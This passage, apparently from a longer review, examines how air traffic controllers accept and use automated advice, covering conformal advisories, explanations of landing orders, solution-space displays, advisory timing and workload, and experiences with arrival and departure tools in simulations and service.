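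Controllers seem to have a stable general approach but vary the details, so a replay of one past solution may look wrong to the controller who produced it. Some of the "own" solutions in MUFASA were also averages of several attempts rather than exact replays, so they may not have matched anything the controller would do.

A tool configured from a questionnaire could still fail to match the controller who filled it in, because what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Seven of the fourteen participants consistently sent one particular aircraft behind the other, yet none of the seven said afterwards that they would solve the conflict that way, and four said they would do the opposite.

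The follow-up also repeated the comparison between matching and contrasting advice, with much weaker results. The nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the matching advisories and 66.7% of the contrasting ones. That is a difference of two acceptances across 36 advisories, which could easily be chance. The five experienced controllers accepted nearly every advisory. Only the original experiment shows a clear effect, and its estimate of 18 percentage points is imprecise.

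### Whether people judge a machine's advice differently

Controllers might also have rejected their own solutions because they thought a machine had produced them. Westin and colleagues tested this by telling the five experienced controllers in one session that all the advice came from an air traffic controller, and in the other that it came from automation. Both sessions included matching and contrasting solutions.

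The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories. The one they rejected was a matching solution labelled as automated, but one rejection is not enough to show a bias. Their trust ratings, given separately for each source, did not differ notably either. They leaned towards the human only when they compared the two sources directly, by marking a line between "human" and "automation". They thought the human's solutions were somewhat safer and more like their own, although both sources gave the same advice. Most of these preferences were small, and two of the five controllers gave neutral answers throughout.

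Acceptance may have been a poor test here, because two of the controllers said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with, one because there had been "no reason to distrust them". Earlier research reviewed by Westin suggests that people often expect more of automation than of a human adviser, and lose more trust in it after a mistake. The experiment could not test that difference because every advisory was safe, but it is probably the difference that matters most when a tool has been in service for a few months.

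### Two controllers with the same tools

A controller's preferred plan also changes with the traffic. In *How do Air Traffic Controllers Use Automation and Tools Differently*, Kraut, Mercer and colleagues compared the two high-sector controllers from NASA's Atlanta simulation, called Alpha and Zulu. Alpha liked to build a complete route on the screen and read the waypoints to the pilot, while Zulu more often gave a heading and turned the aircraft back later.

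In one especially demanding run that Kraut and colleagues examined, Zulu took aircraft off their planned routes 15 times, compared with an average of 4.5 over all the runs. Alpha, who had made a point of using the route planner and averaged less than one per run, did it five times. Even Alpha fell back on manual control because giving a heading is quicker than building a route.

Alpha's aircraft flew an average of 16.9 miles more than the minimum distance in that run, and Zulu's flew 11.8 miles more. Alpha's workload ratings also rose further above their usual level than Zulu's did. These results don't show that the tools made Alpha worse, because with only two people, personal differences could explain everything. Zulu started descents earlier, which let aircraft fly more slowly without long detours, and had years of practice with these methods. Alpha had practiced the new methods for about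 a week, and may have used them partly to help the researchers.

Alpha's behaviour differed from that of controllers in MUFASA, who accepted more automated advice when they were busy, but in both cases people under pressure may have chosen whatever was quickest. Accepting an advisory in MUFASA took one click, whereas using NASA's route planner took several steps and a longer radio message. Kraut and colleagues suggest giving busy controllers just enough automatically generated information to manage delays by hand, adapting tools to the strategy in use, and training controllers to switch between strategies.

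### Should a tool copy the controller?

A tool that imitates its user has practical benefits besides comfort. Controllers can check a familiar solution faster, which leaves time for other aircraft. The tool can also apply a controller's rules more consistently than she does, and designers can leave out strategies that experts consider poor. Westin expects the greatest benefit when a tool first enters service. A familiar style might keep controllers using it long enough to learn where it is useful.

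However, a tool that reproduces the controller's plan also reproduces any fault in it. If she always lands aircraft in order of arrival, a tool that imitates her perfectly will recommend a plan with 570 seconds of delay, and she will agree with it. Westin warns that conformance can raise acceptance and trust regardless of the quality of the advice. Such a tool would score well on most measures researchers use, even though its only benefit would be speed.

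Controllers also have to understand one another's plans. A controller taking over a sector needs to see quickly what her predecessor was doing and why, and a planning controller has to anticipate what the colleague working the radio will do. Training is meant to make their methods alike for this reason, and a tool that adapted to each person would work against that. Arrival managers face an even more basic limit, because all the sectors feeding a runway need the same landing order. The tool cannot show H2 as second to one controller and third to the next. It could still adapt how each controller carries out the order, for example by suggesting speeds to Alpha and headings to Zulu.

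A tool based on a group's habits is easier to share than one based on an individual's. In *Prediction Model with a Logistic Regression of Sequencing Two Arrival Flows*, Jung and Lee used past flight paths to predict which of two aircraft from different entry points controllers would put first. Such a model could give every sector the same arrival order, and that order could still look familiar to controllers. But the model learns whatever controllers did, including any local habit that wastes runway time, because good and bad choices aren't marked in the flight records.

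Westin and colleagues propose a compromise in which a new tool starts by matching the controller and gradually moves towards better solutions as trust grows. None of their experiments tested this. Controllers also rely on knowing where a tool tends to be wrong, and that knowledge would become outdated as the tool's behaviour shifted, so they would at least need to be told that it was shifting. MAHALO, a later European project, varied conformance together with transparency, or how far people can see what a tool is doing and why.

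### Telling a missing objective from a habit

Designers need to know why controllers refuse a tool's plans before changing it to suit them, and they can't learn this from the refusal rate alone. Suppose two controllers each receive 100 advisories to swap the order of two aircraft, and each swap would save 150 seconds. In half the cases the aircraft are on the same route, which makes overtaking hard, and in the other half they come from different directions.

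| | Refused, same route | Refused, different directions | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller C | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45 |
| Controller D | 23 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 45 |

C rejects recommendations that create work the tool's objective leaves out. She is correcting the tool, and a higher penalty for overtaking on the same route would prevent most of the recommendations she rejects. Training her to accept them would make the schedule worse.

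D refuses just as often whether the swap is hard or easy. This could be a habit of landing aircraft in order of arrival, but it could also reflect something the table does not record, such as a short-staffed neighbouring sector. She could work the same traffic in a simulator, once in her own order and once in the tool's, with people working the neighbouring sectors. This would show whether the tool's order really saves time and how much it burdens everyone else. The researchers could also include some of her own past sequences, presented as the tool's. If she refused 45% of those as well, making the tool's sequences more like hers would probably not help.

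## Whether explaining a schedule helps people judge it

If a more familiar plan would not win D over, explaining the plan might. Researchers need to measure three possible effects of an explanation separately. D may better understand why the tool puts H2 ahead of M1, she may say that she trusts the tool more, and she may rely on it more correctly, following more of the good advisories and refusing more of the bad ones. A clear explanation can improve her understanding and increase her stated trust without helping her rely on the tool more correctly. For example, it can make her comfortable with a schedule based on a wrong wind forecast.

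### What makes a schedule hard to understand

The landing times in a schedule depend on one another. In the order H1, H2, M1, M2, M2 lands at 300 seconds, 210 seconds later than it could with no other traffic. It has to stay 75 seconds behind M1, M1 has to stay 150 seconds behind H2, and H2 has to stay 75 seconds behind H1. A controller who wonders why M2 is so late has to trace the delay back through three gaps to H1, which another sector may be handling.

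Sometimes nothing about the traffic explains why the tool chose one order over another. If there is no limit on how far the tool can move aircraft, two orders tie for the lowest total delay, at 390 seconds: M1, M2, H1, H2 and M1, M2, H2, H1. The tool may display one of them only because it examined that one first.

Software that learns from past flights is also hard to explain, because it may predict that a flight will leave 12 minutes late without containing any rule that a person could read. Engineers can estimate afterwards how much each input contributed to the prediction, but this describes how the software behaves and may do little to explain why the flight will be late.

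### Four ways to explain a landing order

A tool can show the binding constraint, the limit that determines a result. For example, M1 lands at 225 seconds because it must stay 150 seconds behind H2. From this, the controller knows what to check. M1 could reach the runway up to 195 seconds later than predicted and still land on schedule, but if H2 is more than 15 seconds late, M1 is late too.

A tool can also compare its schedule with an alternative. A controller can check the statement "Landing M1 before H2 adds 150 seconds of total delay" because she knows that the change puts a medium aircraft behind a heavy one twice. However, the comparison is only as fair as the choice of alternative. The table shows every order in which no aircraft moves more than one place from its place in the order of arrival.

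| Landing order | Total delay | Compared with the tool's order |
|---|---|---|
| H1, H2, M1, M2 | 420 | Recommended |
| M1, H1, H2, M2 | 465 | 45 seconds more |
| H1, M1, M2, H2 | 495 | 75 seconds more |
| M1, H1, M2, H2 | 540 | 120 seconds more |
| H1, M1, H2, M2 | 570 | 150 seconds more |

M1 lands before H2 in all four alternatives, and the best of them adds only 45 seconds. The figure of 150 is correct if the controller swaps M1 and H2 and changes nothing else, but too high if she only wants M1 to land before H2. A fairer tool would find the best schedule that meets her preference and compare its own schedule with that one.

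Showing a tool's confidence is hard because one advisory can have several probabilities attached to it. If each prediction has a standard error of 30 seconds, there is about a 24% chance that M1 and H2 will arrive in the reverse of their predicted order. But the tool's order is worse than landing the aircraft in order of arrival only if H2 is more than 65 seconds late, and the chance of that is about 1.5% if the other aircraft are on time. A controller who sees only the 24% may reject a sound schedule.

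The 65-second limit is a useful explanation because the controller can compare it with what she sees on the radar. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulated copy of British airspace, suggests counterfactual explanations like this one, which give the smallest change in conditions that would lead to a different decision.

Finally, a tool can show every workable option and let the person choose. The table does this for four aircraft. Ten aircraft would have 89 possible orders under the same one-place limit, so a practical display has to show a smaller set, such as the range of times or routes open to one aircraft.

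A ranking of input features does none of these things. Suppose the tool shows that H2's weight category contributed 40% to its place in the sequence, its distance 35% and the wind 10%. The controller can't check these figures against the traffic or use them to work out what would happen if M1 went first. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) nevertheless presents SHAP and LIME, two methods of calculating feature influence, as aids to controllers' understanding.

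### ARTIMATION: more explanation, less enthusiasm

The SESAR project ARTIMATION tried three methods of ranking the factors behind a tool's predictions of take-off delays. Red bars showed the factors that increased a flight's predicted delay, and green bars showed those that reduced it. Nine people took part in an offline evaluation, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) report in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* that controllers preferred the DALEX method but criticised all three for failing to convey why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

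In the project's other experiment, on conflicts between aircraft, a genetic algorithm searched for flight paths with short conflicts, short routes and few instructions. This kind of algorithm repeatedly varies and combines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. Participants saw its solution in one of three forms. The "black box" showed only the solution and the instructions to give. The heat map added green areas where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it could not. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what the controller would have to do if she delayed acting.

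Each trial began with 45 seconds of traffic. Participants then studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they would use and answered questions. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, give average ratings from nine people with more than ten years' experience, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
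|---|---|---|---|
| Understood why the tool proposed the solution (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the tool proposed the solution (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Would like to use the tool in future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

The explanations did not improve these controllers' sense of why the tool had chosen its solution, even for hard conflicts, where explanations could have helped most. The controllers were slightly more confident with the explanations but less willing to use the tool. Eight of the nine preferred the version without explanations, mainly because it let them decide faster. One said that a controller has about a second to understand a tool's proposal.

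The full group in Hurter, Degas and colleagues' *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* had 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. The experts rated the black box, which gave no explanation, significantly more acceptable than either display with an explanation, while the students showed no clear preference. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays. The black box had some advantages unrelated to its lack of explanation. It resembled tools the experts already knew, and it did not have the heat map's coloured areas, which could hide other information on the radar.

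A later analysis, apparently of the same 21 people, found the opposite. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared only the black box and the heat map. They report that people were more willing to use the tool with the heat map, and that brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload. Their measure of willingness combined the same two questions that Hurter and colleagues had used for acceptability. The 2025 paper does not explain the reversal, and the experts still favoured the black box in its interviews. Until somebody reconciles the two analyses, ARTIMATION is poor evidence either for or against heat maps. Even the workload result would not show that people were better at judging the solutions, since a display can also reduce effort by leading people to stop checking.

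### MAHALO: explaining advice that people would not have chosen

MAHALO tested whether explanations could make up for unfamiliar advice. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations in Italy and Sweden with 34 controllers, 32 of whom gave usable data. The controllers first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they responded to advisories in 18 runs, covering every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation in two traffic scenarios.

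The advice followed the controller's own past solutions, the group's solutions, or an algorithm that ignored both and optimised separation and route length. The lowest level of explanation showed only the advised heading. The middle level added a diagram of the safe and unsafe headings and speeds. The highest also gave a written reason, including how far apart the aircraft would pass.

The level of explanation had no significant overall effect on any measure, though controllers tended to respond less favourably as explanations became fuller. The kind of advice mattered, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised solutions and rated them as more similar to their own than the "personal" solutions were. The personal models were unreliable because they relied on six examples per conflict and most controllers had varied their solutions.

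Westin and colleagues think the explanations worked by showing controllers where they disagreed with the algorithm. They divided the controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the algorithm's. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer group did not change the optimised solution's passing distance, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 nautical miles. The equivalent Swedish figures were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles. The researchers made many such comparisons, so chance may account for some of the differences, but the idea is sensible, because a controller who learns that a solution is based on a passing distance she dislikes has a better reason to change it than one who merely finds the heading odd.

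If that is right, a drop in acceptance could be a sign that an explanation is helping controllers judge the advice. It could equally mean that controllers were replacing good solutions with their habitual ones. MAHALO can't distinguish the two because it did not test whether people catch wrong advice. Even "optimal" was a loose standard. For the same conflict, the algorithm's target was 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden, because the researchers had given it different options.

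### Displays that show what is possible

Researchers at Delft University of Technology have mostly built displays that calculate what an aircraft can do and leave the choice to the controller, so there is no single answer to justify. In *Solution-Space-based ATC Support for 4DT Heterogeneous Aircraft-Mix Control*, Mulder, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested two displays that deal with scheduled times, which makes these displays closer to metering than the conflict tools are.

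One display shows where a controller can add a turning point and still get the aircraft to its exit on time. The rule behind it is

distance to the turning point + distance from there to the exit ≤ maximum speed × time left

The turning points that still let the aircraft reach its exit on time form an ellipse. For example, an aircraft that is 100 nautical miles from its exit and on time at 390 knots can cover about 118 miles in the time left if it flies at 460 knots. A turning point halfway along can therefore be up to 31 miles to either side of the direct route. The software removes any part of the ellipse where the new route would bring the aircraft too close to another. The second display plots distance against time, and the controller can drag the arrival time earlier or later within the aircraft's speed limits.

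Seven men from Delft's aerospace faculty, with several days of air traffic training, used both displays to reroute traffic around a sudden storm. They handled between 18 and 43 aircraft an hour, at four times normal speed, and no aircraft lost separation. With heavy traffic and a mixture of fast and slow aircraft, they issued more commands and reported a higher workload. The experiment shows that trained novices could manage a difficult task with these displays, but it can't show how much the displays helped because it had no condition without them.

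*Solution Space Concept for Trajectory-Based Air Traffic Control* (Klomp, 2023) compared how novices and experts used a display that marks safe solutions. Novices used it to find a solution and often chose one near the edge of the safe area. Experts usually had a plan already and used the display to check it. They were safer than the novices but trusted the display less, probably because it marked as safe the tight solutions they had learned to avoid.

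Klomp then added larger separation buffers and marked the inefficient routes. When the experiment was repeated, novices left as much margin as experts had in the earlier one. This is better evidence about reliance than a trust rating because it concerns what people did, though it compares two separate experiments. It also shows that the way a display presents the options can affect which one people choose. If a scheduling display coloured every feasible landing order green, a newcomer might choose one that works only if every pilot complies immediately. Klomp's displays treated predictions as exact and left out altitude changes, so they did not show how uncertain the boundaries were.

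### When controllers want a reason

Most of these experiments assumed that controllers want explanations. Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries whether they do. Six of the controllers had approach ratings. In sessions of two to three and a half hours, they imagined an AI system recommending a solution to a conflict in a busy sector, and considered eleven situations in which they might want a reason for the recommendation.

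All eight participants wanted an explanation when writing a report afterwards, and seven wanted one when justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted to know why the system had treated two similar conflicts differently. When the advice matched their own view, seven did not need an explanation. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted a reason, and the others did not or were undecided. One said they would not need an explanation after rejecting an advisory.

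These controllers therefore wanted explanations most for reports and for supervisors, the two uses they tended to rank as least important to their work. An explanation for a report also serves a different purpose from one that helps a person decide. Two controllers liked the idea that AI could write an account that protected them, and that gives them a reason to want a persuasive explanation whether or not the advice was good.

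In a small interview study about an imaginary new system, five of the eight controllers thought explanations would be unnecessary when they doubted the system, and one said that distrust would make any explanation suspect. A tool may therefore need a record of good advice before people will listen to its explanations. The interviews show what controllers expect to want, which may differ from what would help them.

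*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) has since reported comments from controllers in Britain who were shown two working experimental agents managing simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules, while Falcon optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For each aircraft, the screen marked the other traffic that limited what the agent could do, which is close to showing the binding constraint. Falcon's screen also showed its full plans.

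The markings let controllers find specific faults. For example, Hawk had reacted to one aircraft catching up with another, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots and the controllers thought the slower aircraft had never been relevant. Falcon's plans gave them more information but were harder to interpret. Seeing an agent's reasoning did not necessarily make the controllers trust it, and they became more negative when it repeated a mistake. These preliminary findings come from people who were watching and commenting, so they show that a modest explanation can expose a bad judgement, but not that a busy controller would notice it.

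The ARTIMATION, MAHALO and Delft experiments all concerned en-route traffic. Cartocci and colleagues expect tower controllers to need much shorter explanations, perhaps just a coloured alert, and approach controllers to need something longer, but short of a full justification. For an arrival sequencer, naming the one gap that holds M1 back might be enough.

### Time, persuasion and training

Explanations take time to read. If an arrival manager handles 40 aircraft an hour and its user spends 15 seconds on the reason for each landing time, reading takes ten minutes of every hour. Controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' study suggested a "Why?" button and short messages with only the key words, which would let them spend time only on explanations for advisories that surprise them.

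Explanations can also make bad advice more convincing. Consider controller B, who accepted 56 of 80 good advisories and 2 of 20 bad ones. If explanations led him to accept 68 good ones and 6 bad ones, his correct decisions would rise from 74 to 82, but his d′ would fall from about 1.8 to 1.6. He would be more willing to agree and slightly worse at telling good advisories from bad. The explanations would do more harm than good if accepting a bad advisory were more than three times as harmful as refusing a good one.

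These numbers are invented, and none of the experiments above measured such an effect. Some comments hint that it could happen. Some ARTIMATION participants, more often students, said that a solution different from their own made them doubt themselves, and experienced controllers worried that people who trusted the tool would stop checking it. To test this, researchers would have to mix faulty advisories with sound ones and compare how often people catch the faults with and without explanations.

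Researchers often reply that explanations belong mainly in training and review. Hurter and colleagues recommend using them in simulation until controllers understand a tool and its limits, then switching to the simplest display, with details on request. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which draws on both ARTIMATION and MAHALO, also favours explanations for work without time pressure. It also recommends them wherever the person and the tool disagree, which can happen at the busiest moment of a shift. Kent and colleagues have built a replay for Agent Mallard that links each conflict to the strategy the agent chose and the resulting changes of plan, so an instructor and a controller can go through it together afterwards.

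The reply is persuasive when applied to general knowledge about a tool, such as which kinds of traffic it handles badly, and Masalonis's training results support it. But two ARTIMATION participants warned that trainees who are introduced to these tools too early may copy them before developing their own strategies.

But a controller cannot learn from training that tonight's data are wrong. Suppose H2 is two minutes later than the tool predicts. The tool's order now causes 165 seconds more delay than landing the aircraft in order of arrival, but the screen still shows landing M1 first as adding 150 seconds. If the controller recalculates that figure from the times on the screen, she will get the same answer. A message that the tool's order is better unless H2 is more than 65 seconds late would give her a reason to check H2.

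## Timing, display and workload in arrival and departure tools

Giving a controller a reason to check H2 helps only if she has time to do it. Every advisory takes attention, because she has to find and read it, check it against the traffic, often type something into the computer, and then carry it out by radio. In return, the tool saves her the work of making a plan herself. If the advisories take more attention than they save, it makes sense for her to stop looking at them, even if she thinks they are accurate.

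Suppose a controller needs 25 seconds to work out her own plan for an arriving aircraft. With a tool, she spends 4 seconds finding and reading the advisory, 8 checking it and 5 entering it, or 17 in all. If she rejects the advisory after checking it, she has already spent 12 seconds and still needs 25 for her own plan. The table shows how many advisories she must accept for the tool to save her any time. (The figures are invented, and they assume that carrying out either plan takes equally long.)

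| How the tool works | Seconds if she accepts | Seconds if she rejects | Share she must accept to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory on the radar display, one entry | 17 | 37 | 60% |
| Advisory on a second screen, 4 seconds more to find | 21 | 41 | 80% |
| Second screen, and a second entry that takes 4 seconds | 25 | 41 | 100% |

The advice is equally good in all three rows, but a controller who agrees with it 75% of the time gains from the tool in the first row and loses in the other two.

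Controllers also do the extra reading and typing needed for a better landing order, while the benefits go mostly to others. Rossi (2024), in *Human-Centred Design in Air Traffic Control Systems*, cites an estimate by ENAV, the Italian air navigation company, that the arrival manager at Milan Malpensa saves airlines 30 seconds and about 30 kilograms of fuel per flight.

### Advice that arrives too late

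An advisory also goes out of date while the controller is dealing with it. An aircraft at 470 knots flies about 2.6 nautical miles in 20 seconds. If a tool advises an immediate turn, the aircraft will be past the turning point by the time the controller has read the advisory, decided whether to follow it and spoken to the pilot. Aircraft fly more slowly near the runway, but the margins there are smaller. At 180 knots, a turn onto the final approach that comes ten seconds late starts half a nautical mile past the intended point. NASA's active Final Approach Spacing Tool, which gave approach controllers headings and speeds, had this kind of trouble. Kupfer and colleagues list the format and timing of its advisories among its human factors problems.

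*Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction* (2025), by Chen, Ren and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, describes software that builds the controller's response time into its advice. The software resolves conflicts and does not schedule arrivals. Because a controller cannot study one solution while explaining another to a pilot, it reserves time for each new route: 2.76 seconds for the controller's decision and 17.74 seconds for each of two radio exchanges, one to turn the aircraft off its path and one to send it back. This adds up to about 38 seconds per flight, none of which may overlap with work the controller already has. The software also prefers turning points surrounded by other safe points, so that the route still works if the pilot turns a little early or late.

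In a computer simulation with 60 flights an hour, the method resolved every conflict, even though response times varied. With 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3% lower than that of a version that ignored the controller's workload. That version did better only because it assumed the controller could make several decisions and talk to several pilots at once.

No controllers took part in the simulation, and 2.76 seconds seems short for judging a new route. Controllers in the MUFASA experiment needed about twice as long to answer an advisory. Reserving more time would leave the software fewer routes to choose from, and the reserved periods already filled up to 79.8% of the controller's time, while the simulated tasks took less than half of it. Still, the principle would suit an arrival manager, which could stop recommending H2 ahead of M1 once there is too little time left to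 get H2 past M1.

### Numbers that need translating

Many arrival managers show how many minutes an aircraft has to lose and leave the controller to work out how. If the controller lengthens the path, the extra distance depends on the aircraft's speed. Losing one minute takes an extra 7.5 nautical miles at 450 knots, but only 4.2 at 250 knots.

The Italian arrival manager divides an aircraft's delay among the sectors it will cross, starting with the outermost. In Rossi's example, a flight has to land ten minutes later and the three sectors on its route can absorb 3, 5 and 10 minutes, so the software assigns them 3, 5 and 2. A controller from the Rome centre told Rossi that small delays are hard to manage in the outer sectors, where aircraft are cruising fast, and suggested leaving them to the inner sectors unless the total is large. This seems sensible for a delay of a minute or two, but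 for ten minutes it would defeat the purpose of the tool, which spreads delay along the route so that aircraft do not have to circle near the airport.

NASA's slot markers turn a time into a place on the radar display. In the Los Angeles simulation, controllers said they used the markers 93% of the time in the runs that also had speed advisories, but used the advisories only 30% of the time, even though an advisory does more of the work for them. Kupfer and colleagues give several reasons. The algorithm often calculated speeds to correct an aircraft's timing at a point in the next sector, whereas controllers wanted to correct it before they handed the aircraft over. It calculated a single speed, whereas they were used to reducing speed in steps. It also used the forecast wind, and when the forecast was wrong, controllers tended to go by their own sense of the wind.

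Some advisories were correct but looked wrong. For example, a late aircraft's normal procedure might be to fly 5 miles at 210 knots and then 10 miles at 180, which takes 286 seconds, ignoring wind and the time it takes to slow down. Flying all 15 miles at 200 knots takes 270 seconds, so the aircraft makes up 16 seconds overall, but it falls another 4 seconds behind over the first 5 miles. The controller sees an aircraft trailing its slot marker and an advisory to slow it down. To accept the advisory, she has to check the arithmetic or trust the tool, and either way it has saved her little thinking.

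NASA later changed the algorithm to correct errors within the current sector. In 2013 it tested the tools again in a simulation of arrivals at Phoenix, with retired controllers who were new to the tools. In *Simulation Evaluation of Controller-Managed Spacing Tools under Realistic Operational Conditions*, Callantine, Hunt and Prevot report that the approach controllers again used the slot markers most. The controllers found the speed advisories far less helpful and treated them only as a reference.

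### A second screen, or a number on the radar

Controllers in Rome have had an arrival manager since 2022, but Rossi reports that they have not fully accepted it and make limited use of it, though the thesis gives no usage figures. After observing the control room, Rossi concluded that the main problem was the display. The radar is on the controller's right and the arrival manager's timeline is on the left, and the two displays don't exchange information. To see how much delay an aircraft needs, the controller must look away from the radar, find the flight on the timeline, read the delay and then find the aircraft on the radar again. Controllers often said that the system added to their workload. A participant in the Los Angeles simulation similarly complained that the timeline "took my attentions away from the radar screen."

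Rossi built a simulator that imitates the arrival manager's logic, then designed a new display. In this display, the label next to each aircraft on the radar shows its place in the landing order to the left of the call sign and its delay to the right. The colour of the delay shows how large it is. Two controllers from Rome tried the design separately. After an introduction of about ten minutes, they answered a written questionnaire about still pictures of the display.

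Both participants read the landing order and the delay correctly. They wanted to keep the delay in the label, but neither wanted the landing order in front of the call sign. Both asked for a link between the screens, so that selecting an aircraft on the radar would highlight it on the timeline. One could easily tell more than four colours apart and the other only two, which is a problem for a design that uses shades of colour to show the size of a delay.

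Rossi presents this as a preliminary study. It found a badly placed number, but neither controller handled any traffic with the new display, so the study cannot show whether the display would reduce workload or increase use of the arrival manager.

Moving advice onto the radar display can also backfire. Edmund Meyer, an FAA controller who worked on introducing new tools, compared the reception of three of them in his 2002 personal account, *Controller Acceptance of New Air Traffic Control (ATC) Automation*. They were the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET), which predicts conflicts and lets controllers try out route changes; NASA's Traffic Management Advisor, an arrival manager; and the passive Final Approach Spacing Tool.

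| Tool | What it shows the controller | Where | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| URET | Possible conflicts and the effect of a route change | Separate display | Well accepted |
| Traffic Management Advisor | Delay each aircraft must absorb | List on the radar display | Accepted at some facilities, resisted at others |
| Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool | Runway and place in the landing order | Label next to each aircraft | Most criticism |

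The tool that showed its advice closest to the aircraft on the screen did worst. Meyer argues that a runway shown in an aircraft's label looks like a decision somebody has already made. Controllers also use the radar display to separate aircraft, so they expect everything on it to be exactly right, and a wrong suggestion there can turn them against the whole tool.

The three tools also do different jobs, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of where the advice appears from the effect of what it recommends. Rossi's label may avoid the problem because it gives an amount of delay and lets the controller decide how to achieve it. The amount shown also has to be steady. Controllers in Los Angeles liked a label that showed how many seconds early or late each aircraft was, but controllers in Phoenix stopped using the same kind of label because its figures were unstable.

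### Entries, and plans that miss what people have done

Meyer says URET succeeded partly because it made route changes easier to enter. Controllers notice straight away when a tool saves them typing, whatever they think of its advice.

NASA's Spot and Runway Departure Advisor (SARDA) for airport towers also reduced clerical work. It recommends when each departing aircraft should enter the taxiways and in what order aircraft should take off. To keep its plan current, it can use a record of the clearances controllers have given. In *Usability Evaluation of the Spot and Runway Departure Advisor (SARDA) Concept*, Hayashi, Hoang and colleagues (2013) tested a version with electronic flight strips, an on-screen version of the paper slips that many towers use to track flights. When a controller cleared an aircraft for take-off, she pressed a button on its strip, which moved the strip to the next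 list. The same entry serves as the controller's own record and as input to the scheduler, so she does not have to make it twice. The software updated its advice every ten seconds and sorted the strips into the recommended order.

Six retired controllers from Dallas/Fort Worth tested SARDA in a tower simulator in May 2012. They worked in pairs over 48 runs, some with advisories and some without. On scales from 1 to 10, the advisories lowered their ratings of mental demand from 4.5 to 2.5 and of time pressure from 4.0 to 2.0. Ratings of physical demand and effort fell by about as much. All these ratings rose with traffic in the runs without advisories but hardly changed in the runs with them. The controllers also felt they had more attention to spare with the advisories. Workload ratings they gave during the runs fell by less, and that drop could be due to chance. Average taxi delay fell by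 45% in medium traffic and 60% in heavy traffic.

In the runs with advisories, besides recommending an order, the software sorted the strips, chose a runway queue for each departure and held aircraft at their gates so that fewer were taxiing at once. Any of these other changes could have reduced the workload. Opinions of the tool were favourable but cautious. On a scale where 1 meant full trust and 7 none, the average was 3.2 for the runway position and 2.8 for the position that handles taxiing aircraft. The strips scored 3.3 for ease of handling, not far from the neutral point of 4, and Hayashi and colleagues recommend making the touch screen more responsive.

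In the Phoenix simulation, the scheduler had no routes for small aircraft arriving from nearby airports, so its times for them were unreliable. *Evaluation of an Arrival Coordinator Position in a Terminal Metering Environment*, by Kupfer, Mercer and colleagues, describes how an arrival coordinator with nine years' experience of the job at Phoenix had to fit them in by hand. He took the small aircraft out of the schedule, looked for gaps between the other arrivals, widened a gap if necessary, and told the controllers where each aircraft should go.

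Widening gaps meant changing landing times that the scheduler had already frozen. In four one-hour runs that included the small aircraft, frozen times changed 92 times. Fifteen of these changes were side effects of two commands to reschedule a flight and everything behind it. In four runs without the small aircraft, frozen times changed 12 times. About 64 flights entered the approach airspace in each run, so when the small aircraft were present, a frozen time was a much less reliable target than the word "frozen" implies.

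Every change took effect immediately, so a slot marker could jump on a controller's screen while the controller was steering an aircraft towards it. The small aircraft had no slot markers, scheduled times or speed advisories, so controllers had to space them by other means. Controllers also had trouble working out the intended order. "Where is the Falcon going?" one asked about a business jet that was crossing over to his runway.

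The coordinator had a much better experience. He rated his confidence in the scheduler as high as possible and his frustration as low as possible, and said that the need for coordination had decreased a lot. He did ask for a way to try out a change before it affected anybody else, so that he could compare solutions without making the slot markers jump. The simulation probably made the problem worse than it would be at work, where small aircraft wait on the ground until the coordinator releases them. Still, it shows that a planner can be satisfied with a tool while the controllers struggle to carry out the plan.

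### Work that moves to somebody else

A tool can also make one controller's job easier by making another's harder. NASA ran the Phoenix simulation twice with retired local controllers, who worked sixteen one-hour traffic scenarios each time. In July 2013 they used current equipment and methods, and in September they used the new scheduler and spacing tools after four days of training.

Average acceptance was 8.58 out of 10 without the new tools and 8.17 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workload ratings rose on every scale except the controllers' view of their own performance, but they stayed moderate or low. Callantine and colleagues think controllers more familiar with the tools would have given slightly higher acceptance ratings.

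The two groups of controllers behind these averages disagreed. The approach controllers found their traffic more manageable with the new tools. The en-route controllers found theirs less manageable, because they now had to deliver each aircraft close to its scheduled time, which took more attention than the tools saved. In return, the share of aircraft that could descend on their planned routes without interruption rose to more than 70%, sometimes far above the July figure. A facility that asked only its approach controllers would conclude that the tools were a success, although the tools depend on the en-route controllers, who have the most reason to dislike them.

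The runs with the new tools always came second, so practice with the simulator may have affected the comparison. If it did, it probably made the new tools look easier to use than they were.

### What happened to the tools in service

Arrival managers date from the early 1980s, when the German aerospace agency developed COMPAS, which introduced the timeline as a way to show controllers the arrival sequence. NASA's Traffic Management Advisor also shows planners a timeline, but gives en-route controllers a list of delays. The FAA adopted the Advisor, the forerunner of the TBFM system that American facilities use today.

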